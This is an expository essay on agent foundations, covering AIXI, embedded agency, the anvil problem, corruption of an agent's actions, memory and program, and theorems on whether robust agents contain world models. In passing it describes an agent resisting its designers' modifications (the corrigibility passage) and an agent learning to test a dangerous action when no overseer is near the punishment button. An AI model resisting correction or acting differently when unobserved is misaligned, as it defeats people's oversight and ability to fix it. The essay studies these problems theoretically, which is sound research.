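# How agents should reason about environments that can alter or destroy their own computation

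## The agent outside its world and the agent inside it

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system, such as a chess program, a warehouse robot or a person, that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others. Theories of rational choice describe how an agent should choose, and nearly all of them assume that whatever happens in the world, the agent remembers what it saw, keeps the program it started with and has a working machine to run it on. But a power surge can wipe a real robot's memory, an intruder can rewrite its software, and a fall can smash its computer. How an agent should plan around such events is a problem in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means to reason and pursue goals.

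An agent's *computational state* is its memory, its program and the condition of the machine running the program, which together determine what the agent computes next. An *intervention* is a change to the agent's actions or computational state that comes from the environment rather than the agent's own program.

### The standard model

The usual starting point is reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. At each time step $t$, the agent sends the environment an *action* $a_t$, and the environment sends back a *percept* $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a numerical reward $r_t$. The agent and the environment interact only through these actions and percepts. In the tic-tac-toe example in *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020), the reward is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.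 The *history* $h_{<t} = a_1e_1 \ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$ is the sequence of all actions and percepts before step $t$. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that maps each history to an action, or to probabilities of actions. An environment $\nu$ gives the probability $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$ of each percept after each history and action.

Rewards usually count for less the later they come. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, use a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 and define the *return* from step $t$ as

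$$R_t = (1-\gamma)\,(r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \ldots).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ is there only to keep the return between 0 and 1 when the rewards lie in that range. The *value* $V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$ is the return that the agent can expect if it follows $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after that history. An infinite sum is awkward to work with, but this one folds up into a pair of equations, the Bellman equations, which express the value at one step through the value at the next:

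$$V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) = \sum_{a_t} \pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})\, Q^\pi_\nu(h_{<t},a_t)$$

$$Q^\pi_\nu(h_{<t},a_t) = \sum_{e_t} \nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\big[(1-\gamma)\,r_t + \gamma V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}a_te_t)\big]$$

$Q$ is the value of taking a particular action now and following $\pi$ afterwards. An optimal policy has the highest value any policy can reach. If only a few steps remain, one can find it by working backwards from the last step.

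A warehouse robot has two steps left, and a parcel is behind either the left door or the right door, with equal probability. In the first step the robot can either read a label that names the correct door, earning nothing, or sweep the floor, earning 0.3. In the second step it opens one door and earns 1 if the parcel is there. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, and omit the factor $1-\gamma$, since it scales both options equally. The robot's expected reward in the second step is 1 if it has read the label and 0.5 if it hasn't. Reading is therefore worth $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ and sweeping is worth $0.3 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.75$, so the robot should read the label.

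### AIXI and the universal prior

That robot knew its odds, but most agents don't know which environment they are in. In 2000, Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI as an ideal for such agents. It considers every computable environment at once and gives the simpler ones more weight.

The weights come from the *universal prior*, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s. *Embedded World-Models*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes it using a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, which is fed coin flips in place of a program. Any given program of $\ell$ bits then turns up with probability $2^{-\ell}$. A 10-bit program has a chance of 1 in 1,024 and a 20-bit program about one in a million, so an environment that takes few bits to describe starts out far more probable than one that takes many.

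Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write out AIXI's choice at step $k$, with $m$ as the last step:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \ldots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \ldots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over every program $q$ that makes the universal machine $U$ print exactly the percepts $o_1r_1 \ldots o_mr_m$ in reply to the actions $a_1 \ldots a_m$, and each such program adds $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length. Programs that disagree with what the agent has already seen contribute nothing, and the agent learns only through this exclusion. (If the labels name the correct door in one program and the wrong door in another, a single look behind a door rules out one of the programs.) The bracket adds up the rewards still to come. The alternating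 sums and maxima average over percepts and pick the best action, working from the last step back to the present one, as in the robot's calculation.

Kim and Lee express the same idea using value functions and describe AIXI as the optimal policy in a weighted mixture of environments. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives each environment $\nu$ the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest description of $\nu$.

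No computer can run AIXI, because its calculation is uncomputable. Theorists use it as a standard of comparison, and it is a good one because under some assumptions it does reasonably well in every computable environment. But *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) points out that Bayesian agents like AIXI typically function well only if the true environment is among their hypotheses. AIXI's hypotheses are all computable worlds, and AIXI is not computable, so its hypotheses don't include any world that runs AIXI.

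### The assumptions inside the equations

AIXI is a *dualistic* agent, also called *Cartesian* after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is simulating him. He can base his choices on what he sees, but nothing in the game can overwrite the way he chooses.

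The Bellman equations already contain this picture. The same $\pi$ appears at steps $t$ and $t+1$, so the program is fixed. The input to $\pi$ is the true history $h_{<t}$, so memory is perfect. The action that enters $\nu$ is the one $\pi$ selected, so actions are always carried out as chosen. The equations have no term for the time or energy needed to choose an action, so computation uses neither. If the probabilities of the possible percepts sum to one at every step, there is always a next step, so the agent cannot die.

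One can drop some of these assumptions and keep the rest. Orseau and Ring observe in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) that an agent built to AIXI's definition would compute forever and never act. Stuart Russell's *bounded optimality* (1995) avoids this problem by requiring the policy to run on a given machine and substituting a default action if the policy has none ready in time. Russell's machine is slow and finite, but it is still outside the world, where nothing can damage it.

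Whether AIXI assumes it is immortal is less clear. Some programs eventually stop printing, and no procedure can exclude them all, so the universal prior is a *semimeasure*, meaning that its probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than one. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter, in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the chance of dying. Even under Martin and colleagues' interpretation, AIXI's formula has no variable for the state of a machine running AIXI.

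In practice, this distinction often doesn't matter. In an interview published as Muehlhauser's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau says the standard model is quite safe to use as long as the agent's skull and brain never break or age, and are never affected by drugs, heat or magnetic fields. Injury to the rest of the body poses no problem in principle, because the model treats sensors and limbs as part of the environment. A dualistic robot can foresee that an anvil will crush its arms and cameras, and the so-called anvil problem arises only when the anvil lands on its computer.

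### The agent made of the same parts as its world

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the contrast with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, can hold all of it in his mind, and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to influence, so she is an *embedded agent*. They say an embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of parts similar to those around it.

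"Embedded Agency" warns against treating the four complications of being embedded as separate. Emmy can improve herself because she has parts, and a world much larger than she is may contain copies of her, which would make it unclear which outputs are hers. She can't use AIXI's method because she is too small to hold a complete model of her world. The model would have to include every detail of Emmy, and that part alone would be as large as she is. MIRI describes AIXI's environments as having a slot that the agent fits into, but Emmy's world has no such slot because she is part of it.

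For planning, the change comes down to one extra arrow in a causal diagram. In the usual diagram the agent's action affects the state of the world, and the state affects the next percept. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, a report that their 2019 paper superseded, add an arrow from the state to the agent's next policy:

$$\pi_{t+1} = C_{s_t a_t}(\pi_t)$$

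Here $s_t$ is the state of the world and $C$ is a *policy corruption function*, which gives the policy that the agent will have at the next step. When the world can change the agent's policy, "what happens if I follow $\pi$?" can mean two things. It can ask what happens if the policy is set to $\pi$ now but may be changed later, or what happens if the policy stays $\pi$ forever. The robot's figure of 0.9 is an answer to the second question. The two answers are the same if the world doesn't change the robot's policy.

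Reinforcement learning still mostly uses the dualistic picture. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) call the agents in this picture "decoupled" and propose an agent with beliefs about whole universes that include it. Their proposal is one of several formal models of embeddedness.

### Where an intervention strikes

The environment can change an action after the agent outputs it, edit or erase the agent's memory, rewrite its program, or destroy the machine it runs on. Each can happen to the warehouse robot between its choice in the first step and the reward in the second, and each changes which first action it should choose.

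| What the environment does | Value of reading the label | Value of sweeping |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Reverses the door command one time in five | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Erases the label from memory | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Replaces the program with "open the left door" | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Destroys the machine after the first step | 0 | 0.30 |

Suppose a loose wire sometimes sends the robot right when its program commands left. Its memory and program are intact, and it may even notice the mismatch afterwards. The fault reduces the value of reading by a fifth but doesn't affect the value of sweeping, because reversing a blind guess still gives a blind guess.

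Editing an agent's memory changes the information its program works from but not the program itself. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring's companion to their paper on embedded intelligence, studies this case alone. The agent's code is safe, but its record of the past is stored in the environment, where something may shorten it or replace it with a plausible fabrication. If the environment erases the robot's memory of the label, the robot loses the benefit of having read it. A false memory does more harm, because if the environment swaps "left" for "right" and the robot trusts the altered record, it opens the wrong door every time.

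Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, had already made the agent's code part of an environment that can read and write it. A robot with the new rule "open the left door" scores the same as a robot with amnesia, but it still remembers the label and fails because its rule doesn't use it. The distinction between memory and program is partly a convention, because both are bits in the same hardware. It is still useful, because after a memory edit the old program can treat the record as unreliable, while after a rewrite that depends on the new program.

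A destroyed agent can no longer doubt anything. Martin and colleagues define death as no more percepts and no more actions. The order in the table, from mildest to total, therefore follows how much of the agent remains to respond. An agent whose action is corrupted is still whole and can make up for it at the next step, but the only defence against destruction is a plan made beforehand.

### Faults, deceivers and repairs

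An accident, an enemy or a friend can make the same change to an agent's bits, and the right response depends on which of them made it. Orseau and Ring distinguish accidental changes to memory, such as amnesia after a car crash, from adversarial ones, where a second agent alters the first agent's memory for its own purposes. Their human examples of adversarial changes are hypnosis and drugs.

Accidental faults do not depend on the agent's policy. If they flip the stored label one time in ten, the robot should still read it and follow it, which is worth $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. It can do better by storing three copies and taking a majority vote, because independent faults will corrupt two or more of them less than 3% of the time. Both policies fail against a deceiver who knows which one the robot uses and can alter its memory. The deceiver flips every copy, so a robot that follows its label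 never finds the parcel. Against this opponent, the robot does better to ignore its records and toss a coin at the door, which finds the parcel half the time whatever the memory contains.

An agent's environment also includes its designers. Orseau and Ring mention humans who update an agent with new sensors or more efficient code. An agent that guards its program against every change will also resist repairs. Demski and Garrabrant count this among the open problems under the name *corrigibility*: how to get an agent to allow modifications, or even help with them, when it has an incentive to resist. For example, if the designers want to turn the robot into a floor sweeper, the robot will judge the update by its current parcel rewards and count it as a loss, even if the change seems sensible to the designers.

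The robot also cannot tell the cases apart by inspecting the change to its memory, because a designer who has moved the parcel to the other door and corrects the stored label flips the same bit as a deceiver would. To respond well, the robot needs beliefs about who or what can access its memory and what they are likely to want.

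## What goes wrong when a plan ignores interference with the agent

A delivery vehicle has ten rounds to drive and a choice of two routes. Route A earns 10 a round. Route B earns 12 but passes a radar mast, and after each round on it there is a 0.2 chance that the radiation wipes the vehicle's controller. If that happens, the vehicle earns nothing more.

A planner that leaves the wipe out of its model values B at 120 and A at 100, so it takes B. A planner that includes the wipe counts the second payment only with probability 0.8, the third with probability 0.64, and so on:

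$$12\,(1+0.8+0.8^2+\ldots+0.8^9) \approx 12 \times 4.46 \approx 53.6$$

So B is worth only slightly more than half as much as A. The vehicle collects the full 120 only if its controller survives the first nine rounds, which happens about 13% of the time. The wipe would matter even if it were much rarer, because a planner that must stick to one route does better with A once the chance of a wipe exceeds about 4%.

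The planner that includes the wipe can also do better than 100. It can choose A nine times and then B once, for a total of 102, because a wipe after the last round doesn't reduce the total. It shouldn't switch to B any earlier, because with two rounds left, A then B gives 22 and B twice gives 21.6. In the other planner's model, the last round is no different from the first.

Experience won't correct the mistake, because B yields 12 every time until the controller is wiped, as the faulty model predicts, and the wipe leaves no planner to learn from the error.

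### A wiped controller that keeps driving

So far the planner has needed only one extra state in its model, an ordinary "game over" state with a value of zero, which the vehicle enters with probability 0.2 after each round on B. But a wiped controller may fall back on a default rule built into the hardware, and then the vehicle keeps acting. On average the controller is intact for 4.46 of the ten rounds and blank for the other 5.54, so if the default rule earns $d$ per round, taking B every time is worth about $12 \times 4.46 + 5.54\,d$.

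| What the wiped vehicle does | Its earnings per round | Value of taking B every round |
|---|---|---|
| Stays on route B | 12 | 120 |
| Drives route A | 10 | 108.9 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 53.6 |
| Blocks the road and collects fines | −5 | 25.9 |

B beats A if the default rule earns more than about 8.4 a round. Although the wipe is equally likely in every row, the best route depends on what the successor does.

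One could patch the model by giving the game-over state a value other than zero. The patch fails once the successor's behaviour depends on what the vehicle did beforehand. Say the default rule follows a painted line if it finds one and otherwise stays parked, and the vehicle can paint a line along route A for a one-off cost of 5. Painting the line and then taking B every round is worth 108.9 − 5 = 103.9, which beats the cautious plan's 102. A planner with a game-over state can't find this plan, because it values the wiped vehicle the same with the line or without it. To find it, the planner has to evaluate a second policy, the default rule $\pi'$, starting from the state $s'$ in which the round leaves the world. For a round on B that earns $r$,

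$$V^{\pi}(s) = r + 0.8\,V^{\pi}(s') + 0.2\,V^{\pi'}(s').$$

Everitt and Hutter's policy corruption function does the same job in general form, since it specifies which policy runs next.

### The anvil problem

AIXI's formula has no $\pi'$. *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) works through the consequences in a dialogue between Rob and Xia. Rob speaks for Bensinger and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Xia is a fictional defender of AIXI. Their standard example is an AIXI that picks up an anvil and considers dropping it on its own computer to see what happens.

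One of the programs that AIXI weighs could describe the laboratory, the camera and a computer under a falling anvil in great detail. But in AIXI's calculation, its own maximisation always determines the next action, whatever has happened to that computer. Rob can only guess what AIXI would expect after the impact. It might expect to go on seeing the laboratory if it has spent its life there, or to see better without the lens if it has studied its camera.

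Xia suggests adding programs that stop, or that print a special symbol for death. Rob replies that AIXI would give these programs less weight because they are more complex. Suppose one program predicts everything AIXI has seen so far, and a second is identical except for an added rule, "stop when an anvil fills the camera's view". If the rule takes 20 extra bits, the second program starts with about a millionth of the weight of the first. Nothing AIXI has seen can change that ratio, because both programs have predicted every percept equally well. Their predictions differ only for the observation after the anvil lands.

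Xia gives a good counterexample. A simple program might well continue the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 with 2 and then zeros forever, so AIXI can sometimes expect an endless blank. Rob grants this but doubts that a real life would look like a countdown. Dark spells and punishments in AIXI's past have always ended, so the simplest program that fits that history is unlikely to predict a permanent blank at the foot of a cliff.

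Part of the difficulty affects any agent, not just AIXI. An agent's own record never contains its first fatal event, so survival can only lower its estimate of the danger. Suppose the delivery vehicle starts with even odds between "B wipes controllers one time in five" and "B is safe". By Bayes's rule, the probability of the dangerous hypothesis falls to 25% after five safe rounds on B and to 12% after nine. These updates are correct, but a vehicle that survives makes them even if B is dangerous. Evidence of danger has to come from somewhere else, such as the wrecks of other vehicles or what physics implies about radar and memory chips.

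*The Problem with AIXI* argues that AIXI is at a further disadvantage here. People who see others die, take drugs or suffer brain damage can infer that the same things could affect them. AIXI can predict what an anvil does to a human brain or to any computable machine, but its formula gives it no way to include itself among them.

### AIXI in a body

Hutter also defined AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI that considers only programs up to length $l$ and runs each for at most $t$ steps per decision. It is far too slow to be practical, but a machine could run it in principle, and that machine could fail even if nobody damaged it.

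Researchers at MIRI designed a small game to show this. A robot has cargo worth $1, and a trader with cargo worth $100 is willing to swap. The trader can't simulate the robot to find out whether it will keep its side of the bargain, so it reads the first eight registers of the robot's memory. It trades only if they hold a short program that will clearly drop the $1 cargo on the next turn and do nothing else. A few lines of hard-coded instructions can win this game, but a robot running AIXItl never does, however large its $l$ and $t$ and however often it plays. This is because AIXItl chooses only the contents of its output register, while the trader also reads the registers that determine what runs next.

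One can fairly object that the fault lies in AIXItl's wiring rather than its reasoning, and that people can't rewrite their brains on request either. An engineer could connect AIXItl's output to its program registers, but after its first step the machine might no longer be running AIXItl, and Hutter's proofs would then no longer apply to it. The game therefore shows that a proof of optimality for an agent outside the world doesn't carry over when someone builds the agent inside it, not that an embodied AIXItl is stupid.

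The same gap affects protection against faults. AIXItl could learn that the bits in its memory chips match the results of its calculations and still have no reason to shield the chips from cosmic rays, because in its formula the calculation continues unharmed when the bits flip. It might learn to shield the chips if flips kept preceding low rewards, but only if those flips left it able to learn.

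### Replies on AIXI's behalf

Xia's most practical suggestion is to train AIXI with a pain signal. The programmers would lower its reward a little as it starts to lift the anvil, and raise it as it backs away from a volcano. AIXI can learn to avoid the signal long before it knows what the signal means. Human caution also seems to depend partly on pain, since people who can't feel it often injure themselves badly.

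Rob replies that pain works poorly where a single wrong step kills. Punishing AIXI for going near cliffs is no use if its job is to rescue climbers. The punishments also depend on what the programmers think is deadly, so AIXI has no reason to avoid a danger it expects them to miss. Small punishments won't deter it if it suspects a large reward at the bottom of the cliff, and punishments large enough to deter it might dominate everything else it does. AIXI will also learn that punishments come when someone is near the button, so it will want to test the cliff when nobody is there. Punishment doesn't correct AIXI's false beliefs about its own destruction. The programmers hold the accurate model of what destroys AIXI, so punishment protects it only from dangers they can foresee.

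Hutter has argued that AIXI would not drop the anvil, because people have long believed in an immaterial soul and mostly got along fine. He concedes that AIXI is a dualist but claims that dualism is harmless in practice. But those people also had pain, fear and parents, and they took other people's deaths as evidence about their own. Their beliefs weren't always harmless, either. Rob points out that some dualists think partial brain damage impairs the mind while complete destruction frees it. An agent that generalised from small injuries in that way would handle the magnet sensibly and then drop the anvil. For Hutter's argument to work, AIXI must be able to learn from small, survivable interference that larger interference would be worse. A later modification of AIXI, which recomputes its past choices and compares them with what its body did, is an attempt to make this possible.

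The remaining reply is that any learner has this problem. In the comments under Bensinger's essay, one parent wrote that their children would have been maimed or killed by now without adults watching over them. Bensinger agreed that an architecture suited to embedded agents may be necessary but not sufficient, and that agents also need good data. He added that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI started without a concept of death and eventually arrived at one.

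Another commenter imagined one AIXI running on several machines that share their data. When someone destroys a machine, AIXI stops receiving data from that place and can no longer act there. After a few such losses, it has ordinary evidence about what destroying the last machine would do. It doesn't need a concept of death, since expecting an endless black screen with a fixed low reward would lead to the same choices. AIXI's hypotheses also include worlds in which its actions stop having any effect and some other computable process drives its body. One such hypothesis describes the wiped vehicle and its default rule as part of the environment. AIXI would value route B correctly if it came to believe that hypothesis.

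This seems to me the strongest defence of AIXI, but it includes two concessions. Somebody has to guard AIXI until it has seen enough non-fatal damage, and AIXI can't represent a successor that is a slightly altered AIXI, because that successor is uncomputable.

### Whether the agent needs the model or only its designer does

The discussion so far assumes that the agent works out its own plan, but a designer who knows about the radar mast could do the calculation once and install the rule "A nine times, then B". The rule has no variable for the mast, the wipe or the controller, yet no planner can do better without a painted line or a useful default rule. Russell's bounded optimality likewise measures a program by how well it performs on its machine.

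In the broader tradition behind this view, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of it. It's also unclear what would count as having a representation. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves that if an agent keeps its surroundings within a desired set of states, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about those surroundings and updating them. On that reading, even the installed rule could "have a model" of the mast, though nobody would find one by opening the controller. The theorem doesn't require this interpretation, and a simpler one may make more sense.

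The installed rule's weakness is that it doesn't adjust when conditions change. If engineers turn the mast down so that the chance of a wipe falls to 0.02, taking B every round is worth about 109.8, but the rule still earns 102. If the mast runs only some of the time, the best choice depends on the probability $b$ that the vehicle assigns to the mast running. With two rounds left, taking A and then B is worth 22, and taking B twice is worth $24 - 2.4b$, so the vehicle should start with B only if $b$ is below about 83%.

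*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) gives a general method for such cases. The planner treats each possible change as an intervention on a causal model, and keeps a joint belief about the state of the world and which change has occurred. For a finite number of steps, the value of the best plan then forms a convex surface of flat pieces over those beliefs, like the two straight lines in the vehicle's choice. Standard planning methods rely on this shape, so they still work.

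An explicit model is therefore one way to cope with change. Two theorems from Google DeepMind address whether an agent could cope without one.

### What robust agents must know

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes one decision $D$ and receives a utility $U$. The rest of the world is a set of variables in a causal Bayesian network, which is a diagram of what causes what, plus the probability of each variable given its causes. A *local intervention* changes one variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the others, such as by fixing its value or shifting it by a constant. The agent's *regret* $\delta$ is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible.

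They prove that the agent's optimal policies for every mixture of local interventions are enough to reconstruct the causal diagram and the probabilities for every variable that influences $U$. This holds for almost all networks, and the exceptions are finely tuned. If the policies have small regret $\delta$ instead of being optimal, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows linearly with $\delta$. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

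The proof looks for the point at which the agent switches from one option to the other. Suppose B is better than A by 2 in dry weather and worse than A by $x$ in rain, and an observer doesn't know $x$. The observer tells the agent that it will rain with probability $p$. If the agent picks B when $p$ is below 0.2 and A when it is above, then $0.8 \times 2 = 0.2x$, so $x = 8$. With enough questions of this kind, the observer can recover the whole network, including variables the agent never sees, from the agent's choices alone.

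The theorem assumes that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to adapt to. It also assumes that the decision does not affect any variable that influences the utility, as when a doctor classifies a patient by risk. This second assumption already excludes the route problem, where choosing B can cause the wipe. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to hold without this assumption, because it mainly simplifies the proofs.

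Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, allow actions that change the world. Their agent receives goals such as "reach this state, then that one", and the *depth* $n$ of a goal is the number of steps in the longest such sequence. They assume that for every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable. Its policy then determines an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability $P$ in the environment, with an error of at most

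$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

In their method, an observer again makes the agent choose between two incompatible goals, such as "this door sticks at most three times in ten" and "it sticks more often than that". The choice shows which goal the agent treats as more achievable.

For an event with probability 0.2 and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is about 0.19 at depth 11 and 0.06 at depth 101. An agent that handles goals of about ten steps could therefore give a one-in-five event a probability near zero without violating the bound. For an event with probability 0.01, the bound at depth 101 is 0.015, so even an agent that handles goals of that depth might treat the event as impossible. Richens and colleagues note that agents need not learn such rare transitions. This gap is serious because hardware faults are usually rare, so an agent could be generally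 competent without knowing about them.

They also prove that even an optimal agent need not know any transition probabilities if it pursues only immediate goals. In the vehicle's last round, for example, B is the right choice whatever the chance of a wipe. They then tested the method on imperfect agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee put no limit on the error, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

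### Whether the theorems reach the agent's own computation

Richens and Everitt explicitly exclude changes to the agent's decision $D$ from their theorem. They include changes that remove some of the policy's inputs, so the theorem covers a robot that loses a camera or a stored reading, but in those cases the policy itself is intact. The theorem doesn't cover a wipe that replaces the policy, because it is about how well the agent's own policy performs after a change, and after the wipe a different policy selects the actions.

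The 2025 theorem excludes the wipe in another way. It assumes that the agent can observe the whole environment, that the environment's probabilities stay fixed, and that some sequence of actions leads from every state to every other. A permanent wipe breaks the last assumption, because no sequence of actions leads back from it. Richens and colleagues mention the risk of death, but only as a reason why an agent might have to get a task right at the first attempt and so need a world model. The theorem doesn't require that model to include death.

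Each theorem proves that the agent's policy contains the information and that an observer can extract it, but not that the agent stores it in a separate model or plans with it. The dispute about explicit representation therefore remains open, even for the outside world. The designer's fixed rule isn't a counterexample to the theorems, because it handles one task in one environment and they concern agents that handle a great many.

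*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) does address self-knowledge, concluding that a system must be able to produce a complete description of itself if it can compute any change to its own program without receiving any of its source code from outside. The system has to generate this description rather than store a copy, because a finite text can't contain all of itself as a smaller part. The result concerns changes that the system makes to itself, though, and the requirement doesn't apply if a designer supplies the code.

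The method behind the DeepMind theorems does suggest what a result about outside interference might look like. The vehicle would choose one route for all ten rounds, and an observer would vary what B pays. If a wiped vehicle stays parked, B is the better choice only when it pays more than 22.4 a round. If the default rule earns 5 a round after a wipe, the threshold falls to 16.2. But the threshold is also 16.2 if a wiped vehicle stays parked and the chance of a wipe is about 0.11, so the observer would have to vary what A pays as well. If A pays 20 a round, the threshold is 38.6 for a default rule that earns 5 and a wipe chance of 0.2, but 32.4 for a parked vehicle and a chance of 0.11. If the vehicle switches routes at the right payment for each value of A, an observer could therefore work out from its policy both the chance of a wipe and what its successor would earn, whether or not any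 part of its program is a model of itself. Neither DeepMind paper proves this, and a proof would have to apply the regret bound to the choices made before the wipe, since the original policy makes none afterwards.

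## When the environment changes the agent's actions

The mildest intervention changes only the agent's actions and leaves its memory and program intact. For example, suppose a sorting robot comes to a fork in every round, where the left chute gives a reward of 1 and the right chute gives 0. When a blue lamp is on, a magnet reverses the steering, so the robot turns right if its program commands "left". The robot can see the lamp and, after turning, which chute it reached.

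The agent should learn to command "right" whenever the lamp is on. Whether it does depends on which turn it records in its history, the one it commanded or the one it made. This choice of what to record explains much of how agents respond to *action corruption*, in which the environment replaces the agent's chosen action with another.

### Two versions of AIXI

AIXI's definition specifies its behaviour only for histories that its own choices could have produced. The obvious way to extend it to other histories is to take the recorded actions as given, whoever chose them, and plan the best continuation. Cole Wyeth, Hutter's co-author on the 2025 papers about AIXI, compares this extension to someone who watches a clumsy friend play a video game and then takes over the controller. That person can learn what the buttons do by watching, but learns nothing about the rules from which buttons the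 friend chose to press.

Suppose plain AIXI runs the sorting robot and records the turns the robot actually makes. While the lamp is on, it records "right, 0" every round. AIXI already expects a right turn to give a reward of 0, and nothing in its history contradicts its belief that a left turn gives a reward of 1. It therefore keeps commanding "left" and receiving 0.

Wyeth's modified AIXI doesn't use the recorded actions. AIXI is deterministic once it has a fixed rule for breaking ties, so it can work out from its percepts alone what it would have chosen at every earlier step. Its first choice $a^*_1$ needs no history. Its second choice follows from $a^*_1$ and the first percept, its third from the first two choices and percepts, and so on:

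$$a^*_t = \pi_{\text{AIXI}}(a^*_1e_1 \ldots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1})$$

The modified agent, $\pi_{\text{off}}$, replaces the recorded actions with the recomputed ones and then acts as AIXI would. The robot's history now reads "left, 1" with the lamp off and "left, 0" with the lamp on. To explain this, AIXI needs a hypothesis in which the lamp matters, and many such hypotheses make "right" worth trying.

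The robot loses little by discarding its record of the turns it made, because its camera shows which chute it reached. Recomputing makes step $t$ take roughly $t$ times as long, but in principle, the modified agent is no harder to approximate than AIXI.

### Corruption as part of the environment

Let $f(a'_t \mid a'_{<t}a_t, e_{<t})$ be the probability that the agent carries out $a'_t$ when it attempts $a_t$, given the percepts so far and the actions it has carried out. This is the *corruption function*, and $f \circ \pi$ stands for policy $\pi$ with its actions corrupted by $f$. The *extended environment* $\mu_f$ is the true environment $\mu$ with the corruption built in:

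$$\mu_f(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a'_{1:t}) \prod_{i=1}^{t} f(a'_i \mid a'_{<i}a_i, e_{<i})$$

The double bar separates the percepts from the actions that the environment responds to. In the robot example, $\mu$ contains the chutes, $f$ describes the magnet, and $\mu_f$ is a world where commanding "left" under a blue lamp moves the robot right.

Wyeth proves that the corrupted modified agent in $\mu$ receives every sequence of percepts with the same probability as an uncorrupted AIXI in $\mu_f$. Since percepts include rewards, the two have the same value:

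$$V^{f \circ \pi_{\text{off}}}_{\mu} = V^{\pi_{\text{AIXI}}}_{\mu_f}$$

The probability that the corrupted agent carries out the actions $a'$ and receives the percepts $e$ is $\mu(e \,\|\, a')$ multiplied by the corrupted policy's probability of each $a'_i$. In general, each of those probabilities is a sum over everything the agent might have attempted. But $\pi_{\text{off}}$ always attempts $a^*_i$, whatever $a'$ contains, so each sum reduces to the single term $f(a'_i \mid a'_{<i}a^*_i, e_{<i})$. Summing over all possible $a'$ gives $\mu_f(e \,\|\, a^*)$ by definition. AIXI in $\mu_f$ would also choose $a^*$ after those percepts, so it receives $e$ with the same probability. This proof fails for plain AIXI because what it attempts depends on $a'$.

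Wyeth interprets the result as showing that the modified agent handles computable corruption optimally. But the equality holds for any deterministic policy, including bad ones, so it doesn't show that the agent performs well. It shows that corruption is equivalent to an ordinary environment in which actions have different effects. If $\mu$ and $f$ are computable, that environment is among AIXI's hypotheses, but AIXI may still fail to learn it. Orseau and Armstrong note in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) that AIXI's optimality depends entirely on its prior, and that without extra exploration its performance may not approach the best possible, even on average. The robot will probably try commanding "right", but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

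### From harmless tampering to the anvil

Wyeth uses this construction to answer the anvil problem, the worry that AIXI would drop an anvil on its own computer. Before giving the agent powerful limbs, engineers would show it data about the world and tamper with its computer in ways that do no lasting damage. The agent would see its actions in a mirror and compare them with the actions it had chosen, which it could recompute. Because the mismatches would follow the same physics as everything else, the agent would come to favour hypotheses in which a physical object relays its commands. Under those hypotheses, crushing the object with an anvil would corrupt every later action and perhaps reduce the reward to zero permanently. The agent could therefore avoid the anvil without representing its choices as the output of that computer.

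The theorem doesn't cover this inference. Wyeth assumes that $f$ takes few extra bits to describe once the agent knows physics, although the description must also specify the agent's computer and its connections to the limbs. The step from mild tampering to destruction is a further assumption. An agent that favours simple laws would naturally make it, but the experiments can't rule out some dualists' view that complete destruction frees the mind.

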